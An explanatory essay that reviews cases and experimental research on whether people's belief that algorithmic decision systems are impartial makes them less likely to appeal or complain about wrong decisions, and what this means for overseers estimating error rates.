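# Does Seeing AI as Impartial Stop People from Contesting Its Decisions?

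## How a wrong decision comes to be challenged, and why oversight depends on it

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Some of those decisions are wrong, and often only the person refused can notice. Institutions therefore rely on complaints and appeals to learn how well their systems work. One worry is that people think machines are free of prejudice and so accept refusals they would have disputed from a human official, which would lead institutions to underestimate their error rates. Researchers disagree about whether this happens and how much it matters compared with practical obstacles such as forms and deadlines.

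### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, and nobody had looked at his income. An outside service had scored him by how often people of his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence had poor credit records. When he asked for reasons, the company first said it did not have to give any. It later said it had based the refusal on a statistical score, and agreed that this might seem unfair to an applicant.

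He went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, tried and failed to settle the matter, and then took it to a tribunal. The tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018 (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*), two years and eight months after he was refused credit. A woman or a Swedish speaker would have got the credit. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* summarises the ruling as a finding of direct multiple discrimination. The tribunal banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The company talked about appealing but never did.

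On the day, the man knew only that he had been refused. His screen did not show the comparison that made the refusal unlawful, which was between him and a Swedish speaker with the same clean record. No one ever established whether he would have repaid the loan. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) separates an explanation of a decision, which gives the facts behind it, from a justification, which gives the norms that are supposed to make it acceptable. A person can challenge either. Here the service had computed the score as intended, but the norm was at fault. "Wrong" therefore has to cover decisions that rest on a bad norm as well as those that rest on factual errors.

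The man was the *decision subject*, the person a decision is about. An *automated decision* is one made by software, or by a person who in practice only confirms the software's output. To *contest* a decision is to dispute it by any route, such as a complaint, lawsuit or collective protest. One route is an *appeal*, a formal request that somebody review a particular decision and change it. An *error report* is a notice that a system has made a mistake, and anyone can send one, including a clerk whom the decision doesn't affect. *Contestability* is how far a system and the procedures around it allow people to challenge decisions effectively. Svea Ekonomi's first reply illustrates low contestability.

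### The chain from error to challenge

Diakopoulos describes an idealised process in which somebody discovers a harm, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, argues the case, hears a justification and gets a ruling. Real disputes drag on, and operators may deny responsibility, withhold information or close the channels for complaints. For counting purposes, the process can be divided into four steps. The person has to learn of the decision, believe it is wrong, think a challenge is worth the trouble, and see the challenge through.

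People may not even learn that a decision has been made against them. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that Telangana, which uses an algorithmic system to check who qualifies for subsidised food, cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without giving notice.

Written as a product, the chain is:

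valid challenges = wrong decisions × P(learns of it) × P(believes it wrong) × P(thinks a challenge worthwhile) × P(completes the challenge)

Each probability is conditional on the person having completed the earlier steps, so the formula doesn't assume the steps are independent. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong.

| Step | Rate | People left | People left if only 40% believe the decision wrong |
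|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly decided | – | 500 | 500 |
| Learns of the decision | 80% | 400 | 400 |
| Believes it wrong | 50% | 200 | 160 |
| Thinks a challenge worthwhile | 40% | 80 | 64 |
| Completes the challenge | 50% | 40 | 32 |

So 40 of the 500 submit a valid challenge. If the system's apparent impartiality lowers the rate of belief from 50% to 40% and nothing else changes, the number falls to 32.

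The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so it treats the 40 people who no longer believe the decision wrong as typical of the 200 who would have. But they may be people who would have grumbled and given up anyway. If so, the same 80 still go on to think a challenge worthwhile, the same 40 finish, and the shift in belief has not reduced the number of challenges. An experiment that measures only what people believe about a refusal therefore can't show how many challenges are lost.

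The product also shows where there is room for improvement. If everyone who learned of a wrong decision recognised it as wrong, challenges would double, to 80. If instead everyone who believed a decision was wrong completed a challenge, there would be 200. Which change helps more depends entirely on the invented rates, but anyone who wants more errors found has to compare the two.

### What the overseer sees

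Even if every valid challenge succeeds, an overseer at the end of this chain who counts only upheld challenges would find 40 errors in 10,000 decisions and estimate the error rate at 0.4%, when it is actually 5%. If belief in the machine's impartiality then cuts those challenges to 32, the measured rate falls to 0.32% and the system appears to have improved.

A more careful overseer might look at the *overturn rate*, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change. Suppose 40 people whom the system wrongly refused appeal and win, while 160 whom it correctly refused appeal and lose. Reviewers then overturn 40 decisions out of 200, or 20%. If apparent impartiality discourages a fifth of each group from appealing, reviewers overturn 32 out of 160, which is still 20%. The overseer therefore can't tell from the rate that eight errors went unchallenged.

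When one defect causes many errors, however, a single challenge can be enough to expose it. In Finland, one persistent applicant exposed a scoring method that the company applied to everybody. In the invented example, each wronged person has an 8% chance of completing a challenge, or 6.4% after the fall in belief. If a defect affects ten people who act independently, the chance that at least one of them challenges it drops from about 57% to about 48%. If it affects 500, somebody will almost certainly complain either way, so the outcome depends on whether the overseer acts on one complaint or waits for many.

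Some overseers wait for complaints to accumulate before they act. Christian Porter, then Australia's social services minister, defended Robodebt, an automated system for finding welfare overpayments, by citing its complaint rate of 0.16%, or 276 complaints in 169,000 completed reviews. In the interview *Centrelink Debt*, Porter called the process "procedurally fair". Yet by his own account, a fifth of the reviews ended with the person explaining the apparent discrepancy. That is about 33,800 people, more than a hundred for every complaint. Even if the letters only asked these people a question, which they answered, the complaint rate doesn't show whether the agency was right to raise debts in the other four fifths of reviews. By contrast, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink complaints* (2017) responded to complaints about the same system by announcing an investigation on the ombudsman's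 own initiative.

In a rarer case, a British agency reviewed nearly every decision it had made. Between August and October 2025, the tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Some had cancelled their trips, and others had flown out but returned by ferry or across the Irish land border. HMRC says that staff, not software, made the decisions, so this is at best a borderline case of automated decision-making. By late July 2026, about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases (61%) involved claimants who had proved eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

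The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC told auditors the number of complaints about child benefit had not risen. Managers were instead alerted by claimants' phone calls, which rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, while newspapers and members of Parliament took up individual cases. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report from mid-November that still forecast that about 64% of the cases would turn out ineligible. The final count may leave out some errors, because HMRC ended payment for claimants who never replied, and an eligible parent who put the letter aside was presumably counted with those who had emigrated.

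Telangana's figures have a similar gap. The state estimated that under 5% of its house and vehicle matches were wrong. India's Supreme Court then ordered it to re-check the cancelled food cards, and officials approved 15,471, or 7.5%, of the first 205,734 applications they processed. But only people who applied got a re-check, about 492,000 compared with 1.9 million cancelled cards, so this estimate also depends on who came forward. We also can't assume that every valid challenge succeeds. Bismillah Bee, a claimant in the Pulitzer Center account, traced the real owner of the car that the system had attributed to her husband. Officials conceded the mistake but refused her on other grounds.

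### Why a neutral process might quiet the people it fails

Research on *procedural justice*, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made as distinct from its outcome, gives reason to expect trouble at the second step, belief. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker founded the field in the 1970s with experiments on mock legal disputes. Participants judged a procedure fairer when they controlled the presentation of their own side, whether they won or lost. Later researchers use the word *voice* for the chance to put one's own case to the decision-maker. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed that people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of those it affects, and ethical. Tom Tyler then studied people's real dealings with police and courts, and found that they were more willing to accept decisions and obey the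 law when they thought the authorities had treated them fairly.

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* that decades of research on organisations have linked perceived impartiality to fewer complaints and less retaliation. They add that people who know a procedure is impartial can become more accepting of authorities even when the result goes against them.

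Someone refused a loan usually can't check whether the refusal was correct, so they judge it by how the decision was made. If the loan officer seemed hostile, the applicant can attribute the refusal to that hostility rather than to their finances. If there was no sign of hostility, the likeliest remaining explanation is that the application was weak. This inference is sensible when the process really is neutral and accurate, but it is just as convincing when the process only appears to be.

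Procedural justice theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Machines may do well on consistency and freedom from bias, but a web form that returns a refusal gives the applicant very little voice and sometimes no visible means of correction. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, point out that having a legitimate way to contest a decision makes the procedure seem fairer, which can affect whether people accept the decision or fight it. Procedural justice research alone can't show which effect is stronger when software makes the decision.

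### The machine heuristic

Communication researchers use the term *machine heuristic* for the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever a machine produces is objective, consistent and free of emotion. S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008, in work on how people judge the credibility of what they find online. A reader who sees that a computer, not an editor, picked a news story may infer that the choice had no ideological slant. Because the shortcut concerns the source, a person can apply it without examining the output at all.

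The belief that AI is impartial has some basis. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) note that algorithms don't grow tired and emotions don't distort their output, but they also list many ways in which biased data and careless design produce unfair results. Governments also appeal to this belief. A senior Telangana official defended the food-card system by contrasting it with earlier checks that relied on officials' discretion and "led to corruption".

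But the shortcut treats two beliefs as one, when a person can hold either without the other. *Perceived impartiality* is the belief that a decision-maker favours nobody, whether or not it does. *Perceived accuracy* is the belief that it usually reaches the correct result. Svea Ekonomi's scoring was consistent and unemotional because it gave men fewer points than women regardless of their individual circumstances, which is what the tribunal objected to.

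Not everyone defers to machines, either. Psychologists have documented both *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and *algorithm aversion*, in which they prefer a human judge to an algorithm that does at least as well.

### Three views

On one view, AI's apparent impartiality discourages challenges by making people less likely to believe that a decision is wrong. People who would suspect a human official of prejudice give the machine the benefit of the doubt. Supporters of this view can point to experiments on how people respond to unfavourable decisions from AI, and to the *outrage deficit*, the finding that people are less angered by discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

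A rival view is that people challenge machines at least as readily as they challenge humans, because they resent a decision-maker that never heard them out, doubt that it understood their circumstances, and have no relationship with it that objecting could damage.

The remaining view is that practical obstacles matter more than beliefs of either kind. People don't hear of the decision, can't find the form, miss the deadline or don't have time, and a shift of a few points in what they think about machines hardly changes the number of challenges. The psychological effect could still be real, but it would be small by comparison.

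The disagreement is partly about psychology, including whether people who think a machine is unbiased also think it is right, and whether a procedure that seems fair makes people more willing to use it or more willing to let the matter drop. It is also partly about measurement. *Vignette experiments*, in which people read an invented case, varied at random, and say how they would react, record intentions, and saying that one would appeal takes almost no effort. A legal right to contest may or may not change whether people act on those intentions. Staff and other users can also report errors to an overseer, as can the people the decisions are about, unless trust in the system keeps all of them quiet.

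## The case that apparent impartiality discourages challenges

People rarely question decisions that favour them. An employee who gets a bonus has little reason to ask how the manager chose, but a colleague who doesn't get one may suspect favouritism or a grudge, and either would be grounds for an objection. If software made the decision, the colleague finds no such motive and has nobody to accuse, and so does not object.

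An appeal may also seem more hopeless against a machine. People can easily imagine that a different manager, or the same one on a better day, would have decided otherwise, and an appeal is a request for that other decision. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) argue that people expect an AI system to apply the same logic every time, which makes it harder for them to imagine another result.

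There is good evidence that people who receive unfavorable decisions think a machine is fairer than a human, but much weaker evidence that this opinion keeps people with valid complaints from making them.

### Fairness ratings after a loss

The belief that AI is impartial is common. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which about 54% of people who saw racial discrimination in hiring and job evaluation as a problem expected AI to make treatment fairer, while 13% expected it to make things worse.

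Management researchers Choi and Chao studied whether this belief affects how people take bad news. They drew on fairness heuristic theory, which holds that employees form a general impression of how fair an authority is and then use it as a shortcut when deciding whether to cooperate. People who have just received good news have no need to examine the decision-maker, so Choi and Chao predicted that only people who received bad news would rate AI and human managers differently.

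In Study 1, 177 undergraduates at a university in Asia imagined that they were interns in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Some read that a human resources manager with ten years' experience would settle the dispute. Others read that an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data would settle it. After learning the outcome, they rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on seven-point scales. Participants who lost the dispute rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22). Among those who won, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

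Study 2 repeated the design with 421 American adults from an online panel, who imagined a dispute with a coworker over a bonus. Losers again rated the AI fairer, by 0.53 points (interval .13 to .93), and winners' ratings again did not differ significantly.

Losing affected the fairness rating more than who made the decision did. Under a human manager, losing lowered the rating by 1.84 points in Study 1 and by 2.35 in Study 2. Having an AI decide offset about two fifths of that drop in Study 1 and less than a quarter in Study 2. Two of the three items in the rating are directly about bias, so it comes close to a measure of perceived impartiality. None of the items is about whether the decision-maker got the answer right.

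Participants in Study 2 also rated how acceptable they found the decision. Choi and Chao ran a mediation analysis, which splits the decision-maker's effect on acceptance into a part that runs through the fairness rating and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through fairness was significant only among losers, and was 0.61 points larger for them than for winners. The AI's fairness advantage was 0.84 points larger among losers than among winners. Dividing these published figures (0.61 by 0.84) gives a rough estimate of 0.73 points of acceptance for each point of fairness. Since losers rated the AI 0.53 points fairer, the effect through fairness is about 0.4 points on the seven-point acceptance scale.

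The next two experiments involved more serious consequences. Participants imagined that they worked for a transport company and had caused an accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. A manager or an AI system then gave them no penalty, suspended them for three months or fired them. Choi and Chao first tested 248 Americans (Study 3A), then repeated the experiment with a preregistered analysis plan on 638 people from other countries, mostly Europeans and Africans (Study 3B). In both samples, the AI's higher fairness rating was associated with greater acceptance of the decision and more commitment to the company among participants who imagined being fired. For acceptance, the coefficient comparing dismissal with no penalty was .48 in Study 3A and .29 in Study 3B.

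Among people who were only suspended, the fairness route had no significant effect in either sample. Three months without work is still a heavy penalty, so people looking for a motive behind the decision should have reasoned about it in much the same way as those punished more severely. Perhaps people who had just imagined causing a crash thought a suspension was lenient and saw nothing to explain.

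Only Study 4 involved a real decision. In it, 218 undergraduates clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen, after being told that either an AI or a research assistant would judge their practice round. Whatever their score, they were all told that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds before the final one. Students rated the AI fairer than the assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings also did better in the final round, after adjustment for their first score. Choi and Chao treat the final score as a sign of how much effort students were still willing to put in.

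The students also rated how objective and how unemotional the judge had seemed. Both perceptions were somewhat related to fairness, but only lack of emotion linked the AI to the final score through fairness. This fits the argument rather well. If the students had been thinking about the quality of the AI's method, objectivity should have mattered at least as much. They seem to have cared more that the AI had no feelings about them.

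This result is less secure than it looks because the students gave all their ratings after the final round. A good last score may have improved their opinion of the judge, rather than the other way round.

### From an acceptable decision to a missing appeal

Choi and Chao define acceptance as taking an outcome "without challenging" it, but in Study 2 they measured it with a single rating from very unacceptable to very acceptable. That rating can easily differ from whether someone would challenge the outcome. A fired driver may think the dismissal disgraceful but not appeal because he has already found other work, or think it fair enough and appeal anyway because the union will handle the paperwork. Participants in these experiments had no appeal to make and didn't have to say whether they would make one. The results therefore bear on whether people believe a decision is wrong, which is only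 one step toward a challenge.

In the text of their article, Choi and Chao report how much the AI raised acceptance through perceived fairness, but not how much more acceptable people found a loss to an AI than a loss to a manager overall. An employer or regulator would want the overall figure. It could be smaller, because an AI may also put people off in some other way. An earlier conference abstract by Choi and Chao (2021), *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, reports that people responded less well to good news from an AI because it seemed less sociable. If some of that reaction carries over to bad news, it would offset part of the gain from fairness.

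In a 2026 summary for managers, Chao and Choi go beyond their data. They write that when AI makes a negative decision, people are "far less inclined to question or appeal it", and that the main risk is "not rebellion, but resignation". The claim about appeals may be true, but it is a prediction from the experiments.

The same summary advises leaders to track complaint rates and appeals to catch hidden problems in an AI system. This is sensible if people complain about machines as readily as about managers. If Chao and Choi are right that they don't, the same number of complaints would mean more errors under an AI than under a manager, and a company that compared the two by complaints would overrate the AI.

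The experiments also don't separate wrong decisions from right ones. The harm comes from people accepting refusals they could have overturned, whereas accepting a correct refusal saves everybody time and loses the overseer nothing. Study 4 comes closest to testing this, though by accident, because the verdict didn't depend on the students' scores and so was wrong for the fast clickers. The main analysis adjusts for the first score but doesn't show whether fast clickers gave the AI as much benefit of the doubt as slow ones did.

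The samples and settings also limit how widely the result applies. Choi and Chao dropped people who couldn't recall who had made the decision or hadn't followed the instructions, which removed 66 of 243 students in Study 1. Everyone left in the analysis knew whether a person or a machine had decided against them. A letter from a bank may not make that clear, and a reader who doesn't know that software was involved can't credit it with impartiality.

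The participants were also employees or interns with something to lose, except in the clicking task. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a different pattern across eleven studies of consumers, including people whose applications succeeded or failed. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, and the gap was smaller for rejections. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants hope to gain something, so they pay more attention to who delivers good news, while employees fear losing what they have, so they pay more attention to who delivers bad news. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and leave it for others to test. If it is right, the machine's advantage should be weakest among applicants, like the Finnish man who wanted credit for building materials, and stronger among people who could lose a job or,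 perhaps, a benefit they already receive.

### Less anger at the same discrimination

A person can also know that a decision was discriminatory and still not care enough to act. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in the eight main experiments of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They reasoned that outrage moves people to punish unfair behaviour and join collective action, and that it depends heavily on the motive people see behind an act. A decision-maker that seems incapable of disliking women should therefore provoke less outrage.

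Most of their scenarios resemble Amazon's scrapped recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In the basic version, a fictional technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers. An outside audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars than men. Participants then gave their reactions, usually on scales from 0 to 100.

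| What participants rated, after reading of the discrimination | Algorithm | Human | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice behind the ratings (Study 2) | 59.4 | 74.7 | Yes |
| Outrage at the discriminatory acts (Study 2) | 61.1 | 73.4 | Yes |
| Outrage at the company (Study 3) | 64.5 | 60.2 | No |
| Blame, punishment and anger directed at the company (Study 4) | 54.4 | 59.7 | Yes |
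| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (Study 8) | 49.1 | 66.6 | Yes |

In Study 2, which had 770 participants in the United States, the difference in outrage was no longer significant once Bigman and colleagues accounted for how much prejudice each person attributed to the decision-maker. Their first batch of 240 people gave an inconclusive result (p = .098), so they registered a plan to enlarge the sample. That would be a reason for caution if this were the only study, but five more experiments on discrimination by race, age or gender found the same gap in outrage. The gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to what to expect from the public.

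The deficit in outrage depends on whether people can see a culprit. In Study 6, with 783 Americans and Canadians, some participants read that the discriminating software came from a firm known for hostility to women. They were about as outraged as people who had read about a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the software came from a firm that women had founded and that paid men and women equally, although the discrimination was identical. Applicants seldom know who wrote the software, so they have no culprit in mind.

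Ignorance of how AI works doesn't seem to explain the result. In Study 5, of 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI. Bigman and colleagues also asked these employees whether the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit, try to hire more women, and get rid of the recruiter or the program. Their answers did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human. A sample of 155 could miss a modest effect, but this may be the paper's most useful finding for an overseer, because it suggests that people can be less angry at a machine and still want the problem fixed.

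Outrage at the company followed a similar pattern. Before they heard of any discrimination, participants in Study 3 were angrier at the company for screening CVs by algorithm (23.6) than for using a specialist (11.4). News of the discrimination then raised anger less in the algorithm group, but the two groups ended up at about the same level. Complaints go to companies, or sometimes to regulators about companies, so this result weakens the argument that less outrage means fewer complaints. Study 4 did find less blame for a company that used an algorithm, but its participants, unlike someone who has just been refused, judged that company alongside one that used a human, which may have drawn attention to the contrast.

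The liability result looks the most serious and needs the most careful interpretation. In Study 8, 225 men read that women who had applied to AeonTech were suing it for intentional discrimination under American civil rights law. They also read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. The men held the company less liable when an algorithm had given the ratings, but they may simply have been applying the rule they had just read. The law allows other claims too, and the experiment doesn't show how the same men would have judged one that didn't depend on motive. Bigman and colleagues say they don't regard the outrage deficit as irrational, because algorithms may be less likely than people to discriminate unfairly.

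In Study 7, all 737 participants read about a discriminating algorithm, described either as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, or as a calculating tool. The humanlike description made people see more prejudice, which raised outrage (b = 4.55), but it also lowered outrage by some other route by nearly the same amount (b = −4.40). Average outrage was 51.8 in one group and 52.1 in the other. Anyone who saw only the first coefficient would wrongly conclude that the description made people angrier, which is why the overall effect on acceptance matters so much in Choi and Chao's workplace experiments.

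Throughout, participants judged how an employer had treated other people, and where there was discrimination, they were told so outright. A woman whom AeonTech turned down would know only that she hadn't got the job. People in the targeted group may also react differently. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, while among women the gap was smaller and just short of significance (p = .052). Bigman and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and treat it as a question for later research. If this difference holds up, the outrage deficit is smaller among the people with most reason to complain.

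### Willingness to act

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that where discrimination is possible, people expect an algorithm to treat everyone equally and so are less likely to think its decisions are biased. This was true of both the general population and members of stigmatised groups. Seeing the algorithm as unbiased made people less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory and led them to endorse the stereotypes behind the discrimination. A person who believes a machine is unbiased and sees it keep turning women down may infer that the women were worse candidates.

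Someone who infers from an algorithm's decision that a stereotype is true may not just feel less anger, but no longer see a wrong to put right. In Study 3, Bigman and colleagues included one exploratory question about whether men are statistically better at mathematics than women. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a specialist had discriminated. A single question about mathematics can't settle the matter, but the result gives no sign that the algorithm made people more likely to accept the stereotype.

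The finding about stigmatised groups can hold even if those groups are more likely to consider algorithms unfair. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 45% of Black Americans thought financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of White Americans. A Black applicant may distrust the bank's software but distrust the loan officer more, and whether a switch to software reduces complaints depends only on how the two compare.

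*When AI Discriminates* (Akay, 2025), a master's thesis at Sabancı University, tested willingness to act more directly and found no effect. Its experiments included 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Participants read an invented news report about AI systems that discriminated against women, human experts or officials who did the same, or an unrelated subject. They then said how likely they were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. The American version also asked about sharing posts on social media.

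In both countries, people saw the AI as less of a threat to women than the humans, which agrees with the outrage research. But their willingness to act did not differ significantly according to which report they had read. In Türkiye, it averaged 5.76 out of 7 after the report on AI, 5.74 after the report on humans and 5.62 after the unrelated one. The American averages, in the same order, were 5.11, 4.69 and 5.15, so willingness was lowest among people who had read about human discrimination.

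This doesn't prove that people are as ready to challenge machines as they are to challenge humans, because the measure may not have been able to detect a difference between the two. Even reading about human discrimination didn't raise willingness to act above the level of the unrelated report. The measure covered support for women's equality in general, which a person is unlikely to revise after one news report. Akay also notes that killings of women had been prominent in the Turkish news shortly before the first study, and that disputes over abortion had been prominent in the American news before the second. The experiments are evidence against the idea that lower perceived threat automatically leads to less action, but they provide little evidence on whether a particular woman would dispute a particular rejection.

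Research suggests that what targets of discrimination know about its cause matters. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti first looked at complaints that older Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2018 and 2021. They found 2,244 that mentioned algorithms, software, computers or automation. Of these, 264 also contained words related to bias or fairness, and those were more negative in tone. The count of 264 is rough because one search term matched any word containing "fair", which would have included mentions of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The complaints show that some people who blame a machine complain about it, but a complaints database can't show how many others kept quiet.

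In one of Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's experiments, 366 African Americans read that a hospital chain's facial recognition system had made mistakes when admitting newly appointed doctors to its buildings. The mistakes worked either against Black doctors or in their favour. Some participants were also told that the system had learned from unrepresentative data. These participants were less willing to recommend the hospital when the system had worked against Black doctors (3.24 out of 7) than when it had favoured them (3.93). Among participants who weren't told about the data, willingness didn't differ significantly between the two cases, and it was 4.04 when the system had worked against Black doctors. The experiment didn't include a human gatekeeper, so it can't show whether participants would have judged a person more harshly for the same mistakes.

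## The case that people challenge machines at least as readily as humans

Someone can be quite sure that a machine is impartial and still think its decision is wrong. If a claimant loses a benefit because software has attributed a stranger's car to her household, she has reason to contest the decision even if she doesn't suspect prejudice, because she knows she has no car.

On this view, automation removes one reason to object but adds several others. People expect software to make mistakes that any sensible clerk would catch. They can't follow how it reached a decision, so they can't be sure the decision was right, and many find it demeaning to be judged by a program. Objecting may also be less awkward, because asking someone to check the software's output doesn't accuse anyone. If this is right, an organisation that hands decisions to software should get more complaints than before, and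 its overseers should learn of more errors.

The best evidence that people challenge machines at least as readily as humans comes from a large survey experiment by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND's findings on fairness are nearly the opposite of Choi and Chao's, and its researchers also asked people whether they would complain.

### Two refusals

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues gave 5,000 American adults two stories to read, always in the same order. In the first, a very well-qualified job seeker sent in a CV, did a video interview and didn't get the job. Nothing in the story showed that this was a mistake, since employers often turn down good candidates. In the second, a state agency flagged an unemployed worker's claim for unemployment insurance as possible fraud and denied it. This decision was plainly wrong, because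 the worker met the requirements.

Treyger and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to read either the AI or the human version of each story. They did this separately for the two stories, so some people read about AI twice, some once and some not at all. After each story, respondents said whether the process was fair and whether they agreed with several criticisms of it.

| Share of respondents who thought the process | Hiring, AI | Hiring, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
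|---|---|---|---|---|
| was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| might miss the best candidates (hiring) or make too many wrong decisions (benefits) | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |
| was not transparent | 60.0% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| might be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 44.1% |

The gap in perceived unfairness is about 42 percentage points for hiring and 28 for benefits. Part of the benefits gap carried over from the hiring story, which people read first. Among those who read about AI denying the benefit, 74.4% called the process unfair if they had read about AI recruitment, and 65.4% if they had read about human recruiters. Even the lower figure is far above the 41.5% who called it unfair when a human denied the benefit.

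The wording may have widened the benefits gap too. The AI version mentioned the algorithm at every step, while the human version referred mostly to the agency's "process" and mentioned its officials only once. Respondents therefore had no particular official to suspect of hostility, and the experiment compared AI with a bureaucracy more than with a person.

### Less biased but less accurate

AI trailed humans most on accuracy, by 20 points in hiring and 16 in benefits. The gap on bias was only about 3 points in each story, and it reversed among people who thought the hiring process unfair. In that group, 73% of those who had read about human recruiters suspected bias, compared with 63.4% of those who had read about AI. People who object to a decision are apparently readier to suspect prejudice if a human made it and a mistake if a machine did.

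At the end of the survey, Treyger and colleagues asked respondents to compare AI with human decision-makers in general. Of those who gave an opinion, 58.5% thought AI was less biased and 22.9% thought humans were. On accuracy, 66.3% favoured humans and 18.1% favoured AI. These majorities overlap, so a good many respondents must have thought AI was both less biased than people and more often wrong. Most of those with an opinion therefore already held the belief that is supposed to discourage people from contesting decisions, and it did not stop them from calling an AI's refusal unfair.

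RAND's survey may disagree with Choi and Chao's experiments because the two described different kinds of decisions. Choi and Chao's participants mostly lost a dispute with a rival, which could make them suspect the manager of favouritism. RAND's respondents read about a well-qualified applicant and an eligible claimant, whose refusals look like mistakes. If people trust AI to be impartial but not to be correct, they should view it favourably when it settles a dispute between colleagues and unfavourably when it rejects a sound application. Neither team varied the kind of decision, so this explanation is only a guess, but it would account for both results without treating either as a fluke.

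White respondents judged AI more harshly relative to humans than other respondents did. In the hiring story, the gap in perceived unfairness between AI and human recruiters was 45 points among non-Hispanic White respondents and 37 among everyone else. Perhaps people who have experienced more discrimination by officials think they have less to lose when a machine decides instead, though Treyger and colleagues don't try to choose between explanations.

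### Who would complain

Respondents then imagined that the refusal had happened to them and said how likely they were to take various steps, including joining a class action (a lawsuit that many people file jointly). The published results cover only respondents who had called the process unfair. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the AI and human results.

| Share likely to | Hiring, AI | Hiring, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
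|---|---|---|---|---|
| take no action | 56.5% | 56.7% | 23.8%* | 32.6%* |
| complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2%* | 79.8%* |
| join a class action | 48.0%* | 41.7%* | 61.1%* | 55.8%* |
| sue | 24.6% | 27.5% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Number of people | 1,593 | 600 | 1,842 | 983 |

Every significant difference points towards more action against AI. The differences are modest, and the answers were somewhat inconsistent. Some people said they were likely both to do nothing and to complain, which is why those two rows alone add up to more than 100% in the hiring columns.

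Restricting the results to people who saw unfairness leaves out most of those who read about humans, including 1,384 of the 2,367 who read the human version of the benefits story. It also hides the larger effect, which is that AI made many more people think the process unfair to begin with. Multiplying the two rates puts that effect back:

AI: 70.0% thought the process unfair × 87.2% of them would complain = 61.0%

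H: 41.5% thought the process unfair × 79.8% of them would complain = 33.1%

About 61% of all those who read the AI version both saw unfairness and would complain, compared with about 33% of those who read the human version. For hiring, the same calculation gives 31.7% and 10.8%.

The multiplied figures are also safer than the table because they describe everyone randomly assigned to each version. The random groups were alike at the start, but the table includes only the respondents who thought the process unfair. People who think even a human process unfair are probably more suspicious than average, or quicker to take offence. The AI column includes people like that too, but also many easygoing ones who would have accepted the same decision from an official. The difference between 87.2% and 79.8% could therefore come from the kinds of people in each column as well as from the use of AI. In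 the hiring story, where the human column holds less than a quarter of its original group, the nearly equal complaint rates could hide a real effect in either direction.

People may also appeal because a process made a mistake in their case, even if they think the process was fair. This would have been reasonable for the claimant in the benefits story, who was eligible, but the results don't include people who would appeal for this reason alone. There could be many of them, since 58.5% of the human group did not call the process unfair, compared with 30% of the AI group. If half of those people in each group would appeal, the total share appealing would be about 76% for AI and 62% for humans. If all of them would, the totals would be nearly equal, at 91% and 92%. It seems safe to say that AI made more people feel wronged and ready to complain, but much less safe to say that it would nearly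 double the number of complaints.

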